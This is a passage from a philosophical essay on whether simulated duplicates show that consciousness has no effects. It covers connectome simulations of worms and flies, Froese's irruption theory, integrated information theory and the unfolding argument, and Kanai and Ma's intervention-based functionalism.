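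But neither difference depends on who is conscious. Putnam's two speakers mean different things by "water", and both are conscious. We could build a heated dummy with a motorised arm that pulled up a real blanket whenever its surface cooled. It would regulate a real temperature, which the copy can't do, but hardly anyone would think it felt cold. The sleeper's action depends on there being a blanket, and her meaning of "cold" depends on her surroundings and perhaps her past.

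Persistence is more promising for an autopoietic enactivist, who thinks that keeping oneself alive is part of what experience is. If she is right, part of the sleeper's experience helps keep the sleeper alive. But as with the wedding guests who made the floor sag, this doesn't yet show that it matters whether the process is an experience. She could reply that experience simply is the process of self-maintenance, but then she has to explain why yeast, which also maintains itself, has no experience.

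None of this changes the pattern of movement. Both women reach out at the same moment and at the same angle, and say "I'm cold". If only the sleeper feels anything, her feeling doesn't explain why she made those sounds and not others, because the copy made them too. The reply gives the body a role, but it doesn't give the sleeper any better evidence of her own experience.

### The price of asking for real self-maintenance

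The enactivist still has to explain why self-maintenance should matter to experience. She can say that things can go well or badly only for something that could cease to exist, and that feeling good or bad depends on this. That may explain why an organism has interests. But a tree has interests in this sense, and most people doubt that it feels anything when it goes without water. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) argues that biological naturalists often don't make clear which property living things have and computers lack, or why it matters. Enactivists clearly identify the property as self-maintenance, but this doesn't clearly explain why it matters.

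The boundary between living and nonliving things is also unclear. Schilling and Krauss cite a comparison of experts' definitions of life that found a continuous range of overlapping views and no clear groups. They infer that anyone who says consciousness requires life must still explain which features of life matter.

A machine might have whichever features she picks. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. A robot working in acid that constantly eats away its shell could monitor the damage and release lacquer through tiny tubes to rebuild the surface. It could fall apart, and it would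 work to prevent this.

Seth can accept such machines as candidates, since he thinks artificial consciousness may be possible in machines that are in some relevant sense alive. An autopoietic enactivist should probably accept them too. She holds that real self-maintenance is what matters, so she would need another reason to insist on flesh.

Small changes to the alien's computer make this harder to accept. Suppose an engineer makes the simulated bedroom's temperature follow that of the computer's chips. When the chips heat up, the copy feels too hot, if she feels anything, and throws off her blanket. A wire carries the command for that movement to the fan, which speeds up and cools the chips. She still knows nothing about the computer, but her behaviour now keeps it running. As long as the chips' temperature happens to vary as the temperature of the sleeper's bedroom does, she moves and speaks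 exactly as she did before.

If real self-regulation is what was missing, then adding a sensor and a wire may have made her conscious. An autopoietic enactivist can deny this because cooling a chip isn't the same as producing one. The enactivist would then want the machine to make its own replacement chips too, and would have to say how many of its parts it needs to make. People don't make all of theirs. They get some of their vitamins from food, and a patient with an artificial heart valve is no less conscious because a factory made the valve.

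## Simulated worms and flies and whether functional identity can be reached

The sleeper's copy reaches for her blanket at the right moment because the thought experiment assumes that the alien has a perfect simulation. Nobody has actually simulated even a worm that well. An enactivist can therefore attack the objection's first premise, that a simulated agent could have the same functional profile as a living one. If no simulation matches a living agent's profile, there is no unconscious duplicate to suggest that consciousness has no effects.

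The best evidence comes from small animals whose nervous systems neuroscientists have mapped neuron by neuron. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

### A worm with 279 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 279 of them, leaving out mainly those in the throat. The program stores a voltage for each neuron and uses the number of synapses between two neurons to set how strongly one affects the other. The motor neurons control simulated muscles, which bend a flat, springy rod in a simulated fluid. Forces on the rod feed back to the neurons, so the worm's movements affect what its nervous system does next.

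The researchers didn't adjust individual neurons or synapses in the basic model to make it crawl properly, but they searched for the electrical currents that made it crawl furthest and injected those into neurons involved in the response to touch. The body moves in only two dimensions, the model leaves out most of the chemical signals that bypass synapses, and the simulated worm doesn't start moving on its own.

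Stimulating the touch neurons in the simulated worm's tail makes it move forward, and stimulating those in its head makes it back away, as in real worms. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 earlier experiments in which biologists had destroyed selected neurons. In 19 of them, the simulated worm's movement changed in roughly the same way as the real worms' had.

The simulation's most impressive prediction concerned the AVA neurons, which biologists had classified as command neurons for moving backwards. In the simulation, removing them also left the worm barely able to move forwards after a gentle touch on the tail. Kim and colleagues then destroyed AVA in living worms. Intact worms crawled away at about 142 micrometres per second, both in the dish and in the simulation. Living worms without AVA crawled at 19 micrometres per second, close to the 13 in the simulation.

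*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes another worm simulation, BAAIWorm, which has more detailed neurons and also runs in a loop with a body and surroundings. It does not yet cover the whole nervous system or behaviours other than following chemicals.

### Two fruit flies

A fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated the brain and nerve cord of two flies, a female with 155,858 neurons and a male with 166,700, and connected them to simulated bodies. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs, leaking some of the total away, and firing when the total reaches a threshold. Muñoz Arias didn't train either network, but chose a single per-synapse strength for each animal, using its response to sugar as a guide. The model rests on about 150 listed assumptions and leaves out learning, most of the direct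 electrical connections between neurons, and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis, their feeding tube, in all five runs. If something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted. A disc expanding on one side, like an approaching predator, set off the male's take-off signal in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions, but it never set off the female's.

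Neither fly could stand up, though. They tipped over when they tried to step with all six legs, and in free flight they tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. Unlike real flies, they also didn't extend the proboscis when they stepped in sugar. To get steady walking and flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which could make the flies speed up or turn in response to signals from the connectome.

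He also replaced the simulated muscles with various simulated motors and springs. The leg reflex survived 39 of 40 changes, but walking speed with the added controller ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second. Whether the motors preserve the fly's functional profile therefore depends on how detailed that profile is. They preserve it if it includes only resisting a push, but not if it includes walking speed.

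Added controllers make it hard to tell what the fly's own wiring contributes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), by Minnick and colleagues, reported that a simulated fly found food by smell and that versions with scrambled wiring mostly failed. Muñoz Arias rebuilt their system and got the same pattern, though his fly found an average of 22.8 of the 32 food sources, compared with 30.25 in the original. In both systems, a hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, and the network supplied one number that set how strongly the rule applied. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed, the intact network found 23.5 sources and a scrambled one found 22.9.

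A company has also demonstrated a simulated fly, but according to Muñoz Arias it used only the brain's wiring and steered the body through a few hand-picked neurons. Such a demonstration can't by itself show how much of the movement the wiring produced. Muñoz Arias also mentions a critique in which a worm's connectome steered a fly's body, because its builders had trained a decoder to translate between the two. So a simulated animal can move convincingly even if the model of its nervous system is badly wrong.

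### Three ways to match an animal

"The same behaviour" could mean at least three things, and the example of the bacterium in the tube shows how they differ. The bacterium had a 0.1 chance of reversing after a rise in sugar and a 0.5 chance after a fall, so it drifted 2/3 of a unit per step on average.

A copy could match this average with a different rule. If its chance of reversing is 0.15 when moving up and 0.75 when moving down, its drift is (0.75 − 0.15)/(0.75 + 0.15), which is also 2/3. But its upward runs last fewer than 7 steps on average instead of 10, which a close observer would notice.

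The standard could instead be that a copy matches a single trajectory. This is too easy, because a recording of the living cell's path would pass, even though it would carry on upwards if someone moved the sugar to the bottom of the tube. It is also too hard, because two living cells with the same rule would almost certainly fail it. Each reversal is a matter of chance, so they have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the same 50 moves in a row.

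The third standard is to match all the cell's dispositions, so that the copy has the same chance of each response in every situation. The objection needs this standard because a functional profile includes dispositions. The simulated woman must be as likely as the real one to say that the tomato looks red, and as likely to say something else if the tomato is green. She doesn't need the same number of potassium ions in each nerve cell, unless a difference would affect what she does, learns or reports.

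Kim and colleagues' variations on their simulated worm show how much these standards can differ. They described each posture as a mixture of a few standard body shapes, compared the simulated worm's postures with those of real worms, and measured the error separately for crawling forwards and backwards.

| Version of the worm | Error, forwards | Error, backwards | When "touched" on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
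| Basic model | 14.0% | 12.2% | Backs away |
| Simpler synapses | 11.7% | 14.3% | Goes forwards |
| More complete wiring map | 6.4% | 4.8% | Backs away |
| Same map, tuned to match forward crawling | 1.9% | 14.6% | Goes forwards |

The first two versions have almost the same average error, but one of them crawls towards whatever touched it. The last version is the best of the four at forward crawling, but the tuning that achieved this also ruined its response to touch on the head. If the researchers had tested only forward crawling, they would have taken the last version for the best copy of a worm.

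Nobody has come close to testing all of an animal's dispositions. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of this field, notes that this kind of simulation lets researchers interfere with both nervous system and body in any way they like, which they can't do to a living fly. They also have to slice up a fly's nervous system to map its connectome, so they can only compare the simulation with other flies. Those flies may not behave in quite the same way as the one that was mapped, as the differences between the simulated male and female suggest.

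### Very hard and impossible

Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue in *Virtually Impossible* that virtual humans can't yet stand in for real ones in research. They compare a nineteenth-century pocket watch with a few lines of code that draw its moving hands on a screen. The drawing keeps time, but it doesn't tick, slow down in the cold, or stop after a few days if nobody winds it. They think that for a virtual human to do better, its builders would have to get its personal history, culture and institutions right, as well as its mind and surroundings.

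They also allow that this may be possible in theory. A better program could include the watch's spring, its friction and the temperature of the room. The objector claims only that a duplicate *could* exist, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone building one.

The worms and flies don't show that a duplicate is impossible either. Many of their failures seem to come from missing information. The more complete wiring map cut the worm's average error from 13.1 to 5.6 percent. When Muñoz Arias added some of the missing electrical connections to the simulated flies, the neuron that triggers the jump responded to the escape signal within 0.2 milliseconds, compared with about 0.3 in real flies. But combining the new wiring map with two other realistic changes raised the worm's error back to 10.9 percent. Even so, to deny the first premise, an enactivist needs an argument that something would still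 be missing if the builders had all the data and computing power they wanted.

### Processes that don't separate into levels

Milinkovic and Aru (2026), in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, might seem to offer one. They share Seth's doubt that a brain's program can be separated from its hardware, because they think processes at different scales, from the chemistry of a cell to activity across the whole brain, depend too closely on one another. They call this "scale inseparability" and think it evolved to save energy. They also claim that the brain combines discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuously varying quantities. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, they think both features are essential to how the brain computes.

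If they are right, a simulation that includes only the firing of neurons will go wrong, but it doesn't follow that every simulation will. Suppose a neuron fires whenever its input is above a threshold, which starts at 10. Each firing uses up fuel and raises the threshold by 1, and each rest lowers it by 1. If the input stays at 12.5, the neuron fires three times, rests, and then alternates between firing and resting. A copy that ignores fuel fires at every step. Firing and fuel are inseparable in the sense that we can't predict either one without the other, yet a program that keeps track of both gets every step right. Adding more levels makes the program longer and slower, but doesn't make the simulation impossible.

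Continuous quantities are a better candidate for something a digital computer can't copy, since it has to round them. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post, replies that a biological system is never exactly repeatable anyway, so the rounding error only has to be smaller than the variation already present. If a neuron's voltage varies by 0.5 millivolts from one trial to the next, a computer that rounds to the nearest hundredth of a millivolt adds an error of at most 0.005 millivolts.

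Small errors can grow, however. If this one doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would exceed the natural variation after 70 milliseconds, and the simulation would then diverge from the real neuron. But the natural variation would grow too, so the neuron wouldn't repeat its own earlier path either. Rounding makes it hopeless to match a single trajectory, but the objection doesn't require that. Rounding should matter much less for matching dispositions, although nobody has proved this for a whole brain.

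An enactivist might insist that even a tiny difference in dispositions counts. Suppose rounding changes the bacterium's chance of reversing from 0.1 to 0.1000001. The first premise is then strictly false of the two cells, but noticing the difference would take about ten trillion steps. An enactivist who relied on differences this small would be giving consciousness an effect that nobody could ever observe. She would also have to explain why that effect was due to the missing consciousness and not to the rounding.

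Milinkovic and Aru may not want to deny the first premise anyway. According to the summary in Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they claim that a mind may need a different kind of physical system, and their argument doesn't depend on digital systems being unable to become more capable. Chandaria and colleagues similarly treat theories that depend on a particular material as limiting which systems can realize a given organization. That is a reason to accept the objection's second premise, that the simulated woman isn't conscious. If she still says and does everything the real woman would, the epiphenomenalism objection applies to Milinkovic and Aru as well.

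Someone who does use their argument against the first premise has to hold that ions, electric fields and fuel supplies eventually affect what a person says, in ways that no simulation could capture. In that case, the fine physical details cause what the person says, and consciousness helps cause it only if it consists at least partly of such details. Since these details are mostly inside the skull, Block could accept all of this without agreeing that the woman's engagement with the tomato is part of her experience.

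### Irruption theory

Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, makes a much stronger claim. He and Taguchi had already complained that enactivists don't show how meaning as such affects behaviour. He now traces the problem to their identifying a motivation's influence with the activity of the organism as a whole physical system. If the system's physical dynamics already account for the behaviour, he argues, it makes no further difference that anything matters to the organism. His own theory starts from three assumptions:

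1. An agent's motivations make a difference, as motivations, to the physical processes behind its behaviour.
2. Nobody can measure how they do this.
3. Those physical processes don't completely determine what the agent does.

Froese infers that the more motivated an activity is, the less its physical basis determines it. An "irruption" is the extra unpredictability that appears in the body when a motivation is involved. He uses "motivation" to mean any reason, desire or goal, as well as the way an organism regulates its own body.

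When the woman reaches for the tomato because she is hungry, her hunger loosens the physical constraints on her neurons rather than pushing particular ones in the right direction. Some tiny events then happen that nothing physical had determined. Her nervous system is so delicately balanced that it amplifies these events until they affect her movements. The events are arbitrary in themselves, but years of eating have shaped her body so that it settles into a useful movement, such as reaching, instead of a random twitch.

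If motivation works this way, the first premise is false, because a simulation that contained every physical fact about the woman would still lack something that affects what she does.

### Measuring irruptions

Froese proposes to look for irruptions by measuring the entropy of signals from the brain and body. Entropy is average surprisal, the quantity in Wiese's argument. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit:

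entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. If a neuron has a 0.1 chance of firing in each hundredth of a second, independently of what it did before, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. If the chance is 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The theory predicts that signals like these will become less predictable when an agent is more involved in what she is doing.

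Froese's later *Irruption and Absorption* adds that action and perception should have opposite effects on the body, and that different bodily processes should vary together less during irruptions. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* extends the theory to pairs of people and examines whether their personal involvement could explain why their brain activity sometimes desynchronizes.

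Some existing findings fit this idea. Brain activity has lower entropy in dreamless sleep than in waking life, and higher entropy under psychedelics. Froese also cites work by Schurger and colleagues suggesting that random fluctuations in the brain increase when someone starts to move voluntarily.

But these researchers weren't testing irruption theory, and other theories can explain the same results. To apply the findings about sleep and drugs, Froese has to assume that a higher level of consciousness brings at least a certain level of motivation. This seems doubtful for someone lying on a sofa, hallucinating on a psychedelic drug.

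A bigger problem is that high entropy doesn't show that anything is physically undetermined. A computer's random-number generator can produce a string of zeros and ones with almost 1 bit of entropy per digit, even though its program and starting number determine every digit. Brain recordings capture only a small part of the brain's physical state, so most of their unpredictability could come from unrecorded parts. To find an irruption, researchers would have to show that some unpredictability remained after accounting for all the relevant physical facts, and that it increased with motivation. Froese expects irruptions to be extremely small, which makes this even harder, and the amplification he relies on would also amplify ordinary heat noise.

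### Simulated noise

Bishop (2023), in *Review of: "Artificial Consciousness"*, links Froese's theory to the limits of machines. He says that a program's current state and instructions completely determine its next step, so a computational account has no room for a mind with its own causal power.

This is true of an ordinary program running on its own, but engineers can connect a computer to a source of physical noise, such as radioactive decay. If the woman's neurons fire with a probability of 0.5 when she is hungry and 0.1 when she isn't, the simulated woman's neurons can do the same. The two women would rarely make exactly the same movements, but they would have the same dispositions.

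Froese could reply that the woman's noise comes from her hunger and the copy's comes from a lump of uranium. That may be so, but the first premise only requires the behaviour to have the same chances, whatever produces it. To deny that the simulation could match those chances, he would need to say that we cannot tell how motivated the woman is from any physical fact about her, such as her blood sugar or how long ago she ate. Her motivation would have to vary at least partly independently of her whole body and surroundings.

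This commits Froese to more than indeterminism. Quantum physics may leave individual events undetermined, but it still gives their probabilities. If motivations don't change those probabilities, a simulation can use the same ones. So the theory answers the objection only if motivations do change them, which would mean that physics can't correctly predict even the probabilities of events inside living bodies. Froese acknowledges that many people will find the metaphysics hard to accept. He offers no mechanism by which a motivation could have this effect, and he suspects that there may be no way to describe one, even in principle.

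Unpredictability isn't the same as agency, either. A roulette wheel is unpredictable but doesn't act for reasons, while a thirsty woman who accepts a glass of water acts predictably and for a good reason. Froese answers that the body's history turns irruptions into suitable actions. His best illustration comes from simulated neural networks that learn from their own past states. When researchers occasionally reset such a network to an arbitrary state and let it settle again, it gradually gets better at finding good solutions. But the resets work just as well when a program with no desires makes them. The network's learning explains why the disturbances are useful, and a simulated woman could have both the learning and the disturbances.

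Froese also leaves conscious experience for later work. If his theory is true, motivations have effects, but some motivations may belong to organisms that feel nothing. Even if we extend the theory to the woman's experience of the tomato, the irruption is arbitrary and has no direction. It might help explain why she spoke when she could have kept quiet, but her trained body made the word come out as "red".

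## The computer that reproduces a network's outputs and whether causal structure matters

Even if a simulation could match everything an animal is disposed to do, an enactivist could point out that it produces that behavior differently. Two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in their causal structure, and consciousness might depend on that structure. The most precise version of this idea comes from researchers who aren't enactivists, and one of their main examples is a four-part circuit.

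### Four gates and 117 gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of systems made of simple units that are either on or off. In each pair, a basic computer runs a program that simulates the other system, and the two are functionally equivalent. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022, later updated) describes one such pair. One system is a network of four logic gates, which switch on or off depending on their inputs, and the other is a general-purpose computer built from 117 gates. Given the right program, the computer does whatever the four-gate network does.

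Findlay and colleagues compared the network and the computer using integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Its central quantity measures how much a system is a single whole rather than a collection of parts.

Suppose two lamps, A and B, are wired so that at each step each lamp copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then A is certain to be off and B on at the next step. If we cut the wire from B to A and let a coin toss decide A's signal, we can predict A's next state correctly only half the time, so the cut has made a difference. But if each lamp had been copying its own previous state, cutting every wire between them would have changed nothing, because they would have been two separate one-lamp systems all along.

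Integrated information, written φ, roughly measures what a system loses when it is divided in the way that damages it least. According to IIT, a set of units is conscious if its φ is above zero and higher than that of any overlapping set. The character of its experience corresponds to the whole pattern of causes and effects among its units, and a second quantity, Φ, measures the total amount of structure in that pattern.

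The four-gate network has a φ above zero, and its pattern contains many causes and effects. The 117-gate computer as a whole has a φ of zero, so it can be divided in some way without losing anything. Small parts of the computer, such as its clock and memory registers, have a φ above zero, but their patterns are trivial. Those patterns would be the same if the computer were simulating something else, so a better program wouldn't make them less trivial.

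Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. They didn't calculate φ for a brain or a laptop. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that each component of a computer is connected to very few others, which is a reason to expect the same result at larger scales. But they only "suspect" that a computer would break up into many tiny systems.

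### What an enactivist can borrow

IIT is about as far from enactivism as Block's view is. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) state in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that a conscious system's structure depends on interactions within it, not with its environment, though the environment can trigger one state or another. Mayner (2023) adds in *Integrated Information Theory* that an experience has the same meaning whether it occurs in a dream or because of something in front of the person. On this view, the woman's hands, legs and tomato aren't part of her experience.

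IIT doesn't require life either. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes it as a theory in which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain could be conscious in the same sense as we are if its parts constrained one another in nearly the same way as ours do.

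An enactivist can borrow the observation that systems with the same behaviour can have different causal structures, which is true whether or not φ has anything to do with consciousness. She can therefore look to causal structure for the difference between a living agent and a simulated one, even if they never behave differently. But she has to say which causal structure matters, and her candidate will have to include the body.

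### Unfolding a loop

The best-known objection to theories of this kind starts from a way of removing feedback from a circuit without changing what it does.

A unit might store one bit, 0 or 1, and update it by combining each new input with the stored bit using "exclusive-or", which gives 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. If the unit starts at 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it changes to 1, stays at 1, and then returns to 0. The stored bit is 1 whenever the unit has received an odd number of 1s.

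A chain of three separate gates can produce the same outputs. The first gate combines the first input with 0, the second combines the first gate's output with the second input, and the third combines the second gate's output with the third input. Their outputs are 1, 1 and 0, the same as the unit's. The two devices agree on all eight possible sequences of three inputs, but the chain has no feedback, since each gate operates only once and passes its result on.

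Engineers can "unfold" larger networks in the same way. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) compares a strongly integrated network with an unfolded version that matched its outputs for at least four time steps, over 9⁴ = 6,561 input states. By IIT's measure, the original would be conscious in every state and the copy in none. The paper presents this as a consequence of IIT rather than as a problem for it.

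The unfolded copy has to be much bigger. A network of four units that updates a hundred times a second would need 24,000 separate nodes to run for a minute, and unfolding a whole brain would take more nodes than any brain could hold. But two systems can differ in Φ without differing in size. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two such circuits for an electronic tollbooth. Both use three bits, and every internal state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Only one of them has feedback, and its Φ is above zero, while the other's is zero.

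### False or untestable

Adrien Doerig and three colleagues turned this into the "unfolding argument" in 2019. Researchers learn what people experience mainly from what those people say and do. A network with feedback and its unfolded copy would give the same answers to every question the researchers asked. If the researchers believe both sets of answers, the copy is conscious and IIT is false. If they doubt the copy's answers, they need a reason other than its lack of feedback, because whether feedback matters is what they were trying to find out. So IIT is either false or untestable, as is any theory on which consciousness depends on causal structure and can vary while the outputs stay the same.

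Supporters of IIT accept that outputs can't settle the question. *What we are is more than what we do* argues that consciousness is about "being" rather than "doing", so functional criteria alone can't show whether a system has it. A reply by Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun, also from 2019, calls in its title for a science beyond functionalism and behaviourism.

The usual way to get evidence for IIT is to test it on people, whose reports nobody doubts, and then extend it to machines. Mayner describes one such test, in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into someone's brain, record the electrical response, and work out how far a computer could compress the recording. A response that is hard to compress suggests a brain whose parts both affect one another and have many possible states, which is what IIT requires for consciousness. The resulting index has been very good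 at telling conscious people from unconscious ones, across sleep, dreaming, several anaesthetics and brain injuries. Mayner also thinks IIT can explain why people seem not to need the cerebellum for consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. The explanation is that the cerebellum's wiring is modular and mostly runs one way.

This evidence shows that experiments can bear on the theory, but I don't think it answers the unfolding argument. When someone falls into a dreamless sleep, both her brain's causal structure and what her brain can do change, so a functionalist can explain the results just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a case in which only the structure changed, but then the reports would stay the same.

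Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that unfolding makes two systems equivalent only in their inputs and outputs, and that experimenters can tell them apart by interfering with their insides. That is true, so the claim that the two have different structures is a scientific one. But Doerig and his colleagues doubted that anything found inside the systems could show which one was conscious; they never denied that someone could look. Kanai and Ma deliberately leave open whether what the unfolded system lacks matters for consciousness.

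### Whether enactivists face the same dilemma

Taken literally, the unfolding argument does not apply to sensorimotor enactivism. Suppose surgeons replaced the brain of the woman in the kitchen with an unfolded copy. No signal inside the copy would return to a part it had already passed through. But when the copy sent the command to step left, her legs would move, the tomato would look different, and new signals would arrive from her eyes. The loop between her and the kitchen would still exist. According to IIT, she would be unconscious, or very nearly so, but an enactivist who thinks the loop that matters for consciousness runs through the world has no particular reason to agree.

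The problem returns when we replace the part the autopoietic enactivist does care about, the living body. Suppose a computer simulates a woman's body and kitchen, and the simulated woman says the same things as the original. If the enactivist trusts both women's reports, she has to give up her theory. If she doubts the simulated woman's report, she can't give the lack of a living body as her reason, because whether consciousness requires one is the question. So a theory on which real bodily interaction matters to consciousness, even when behaviour stays the same, seems to face the dilemma.

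The enactivist can reply that engineers have built unfolded circuits, whereas nobody has built a simulated woman. That is true, but her theory already implies a verdict on the simulated woman, and the objection is about what could support that verdict. She can also reply that the real and simulated women are easy to tell apart, because only the real one eats tomatoes. But observing this difference isn't the same as observing that only one of them has experiences.

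Functionalists avoid the objection more easily. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) considers a machine and a universal computer that simulates it. The two go through different internal states and may take different numbers of steps, but their inputs and outputs are related in the same way. If a theory's verdict on consciousness depends only on that relation, the verdict is the same for both, so swapping one for the other can't make it conflict with the reports. Degenaar and O'Regan's sensorimotor enactivism, on which a machine with our skills and our talk is conscious, avoids the objection in much the same way. An autopoietic enactivist can't use this defence unless she accepts that the simulated woman is conscious too.

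### States with the same future

Kanai and Ma are functionalists, but they think it is a mistake to consider only inputs and outputs. Their own earlier theory made that mistake. It defined a system's functional states by what the system would do next:

*b*(*x*, *w*) = *o*(δ(*x*, *w*))

Here *x* is the system's current state, and *w* is any sequence of future inputs. δ(*x*, *w*) is the state the system would reach after those inputs, and *o* gives its output in that state. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same if *b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every *w*.

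Suppose a device counts the 1s it receives and lights a lamp whenever the total is odd. Totals of 3 and 5 are different physical states, but the lamp is on in both, and any further inputs will affect it in the same way, so the formula treats them as one functional state. Merging all the odd totals and all the even ones leaves two states, which are exactly those of the one-bit unit. This result is attractive because the device's future behaviour determines how its states are grouped, so nobody has to decide what they mean.

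The difficulty is that the formula gives a lookup table the same functional structure as the unit. Such a table has one row for every possible history of inputs, with the right output for each, and needs 2,097,150 rows to cover histories of up to 20 inputs. The rows for "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow, so the formula merges them, and it keeps merging rows until only two states remain, as in the unit.

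The same would be true of an enormous table that listed everything that could happen to the woman and what she would do in each case. Its answer that the tomato looked red would come from a row where someone had written it. If her functional structure is all that consciousness requires, the table is as conscious as she is. Kanai and Ma accept that this follows from the formula and conclude that the formula leaves something out.

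### Interfering with the insides

To repair it, they add interventions on a system's internal parts and readings taken from those parts. Two states now count as the same only if they would lead to the same readings after every such intervention and every sequence of inputs. Their example is a circuit with two registers, but the one-bit unit and its unfolded chain are enough to show how this works. Suppose we jam one component in each device so that it always reads 0, then give each device the inputs 1, 0 and 1.

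| What we jam at 0 | Successive outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in either device | 1, 1, 0 |
| The one-bit unit | 0, 0, 0 |
| The chain's first gate | 0, 0, 1 |
| The chain's second gate | 1, 0, 1 |
| The chain's third gate | 1, 1, 0 |

No change to a single gate in the chain has the same effect as jamming the unit. We would have to jam all three gates, because the unit does repeatedly what the chain divides among three components. In Kanai and Ma's terms, the devices match at the boundary but not in their mechanisms. A lookup table doesn't match either, because it has no part that does the unit's job and could be jammed.

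The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that, with an ingenious enough code, someone could pair the states of a rock with the states of a mind. To rule out such pairings, Kanai and Ma count only distinctions that belong to the system itself, which means that altering one of them has to change what happens next in a lawful way. The rock fails this test because moving its atoms would not produce the changes that the code predicts.

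The components must also do something on the actual run. This requirement is meant to address a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who described a machine whose working parts go through one fixed series of motions, with spare machinery attached that would take over if the inputs were different. It is hard to see how machinery that never moves could determine whether the machine is having an experience now. Kanai and Ma exclude such idle parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that IIT, by contrast, counts even inactive elements. For example, a lamp that stays off can still constrain what happens to the lamps connected to it.

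### The demand to name what is missing

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's own organization, including how its internal parts respond to interventions, then a simulation that realizes the same organization as a conscious being is also conscious. They prove this as a theorem, but say it follows almost immediately from the definitions. They don't claim that consciousness does depend on organization this way, or that any existing computer has the right kind of organization.

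The theorem is meant to change what someone must argue to deny that a simulated brain is conscious. They can't just say that it is a simulation, but must name a structure the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it.

IIT can meet the first part of this demand because it defines φ and includes a method for calculating it. The 117-gate computer shows how much the two views differ. For each gate in the small network, the computer presumably has a memory cell that stores the gate's current state. If an experimenter flips one of these cells, the simulated network should continue as the real one would if she had flipped the corresponding gate. So the computer seems to have a fair chance of passing Kanai and Ma's repaired test, even though its φ is zero.

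Kanai and Ma disagree with Albantakis and colleagues about what to count as a unit. Kanai and Ma object that analysing the computer gate by gate already treats it from outside as a piece of hardware, and that its own organization might be clearer in larger units that combine many gates. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit to be irreducible within itself, and they expect real neurons to meet this condition and simulated ones not to. IIT also holds that a system is conscious only at the scale with the highest φ, whereas Kanai and Ma think it might be conscious at several scales at once.

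They admit that they have no rule for choosing the scale, which I think weakens their demand somewhat. Whether a simulation has "the same organization" as a brain depends on how finely we describe both, so a critic can fairly ask them to specify the scale before he says what is missing at that scale.

An enactivist can try to meet the demand too. Kanai and Ma let her include the body and surroundings, as long as the simulation can have virtual ones. If she says that the body has to be real, they will ask what a real body does that a virtual one can't. Jamming the woman's knee affects what she sees in the same way that jamming the simulated woman's computed knee affects what the simulated woman sees, so the enactivist needs some other difference. Wiese's point that a stored knee affects a stored eye only through a processor is one possible answer, and self-maintenance is another. Kanai and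 Ma can accept either as a structure that the simulation lacks, but they would still want to know why it matters, and enactivists have said less about that.

### What causes the words

If consciousness depends on causal structure as IIT claims, it can be present or absent while behaviour stays the same. Tononi and colleagues still argue that consciousness has effects. They compare two cases in which someone's hand goes up. In one, she raises it because she has decided to ask a question. In the other, she is deeply asleep and a burst of activity in her spinal cord lifts it. They trace the first movement to a single large structure in her brain, which on their theory is her experience of deciding, and the second only to many tiny, separate causes.

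They go further and claim that only what exists for itself can properly cause anything. By this standard the 117-gate computer doesn't cause its own outputs, because it doesn't exist as a whole in the required sense, and only its small parts are causes. So on their view, the real woman's experience is responsible for her saying that the tomato looks red, but no single thing is responsible when the simulated woman says it.

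If the test is production, this gives consciousness as large a causal role as anyone could ask for, but it doesn't make the words any different. Tononi and colleagues say that the more conscious a thing is, the more strongly it can cause. They measure causal strength by much the same principles as consciousness, so it is no surprise that the two go together. The difference in strength need not show up in behavior, since one strong cause and many weak ones can raise a hand to the same height.

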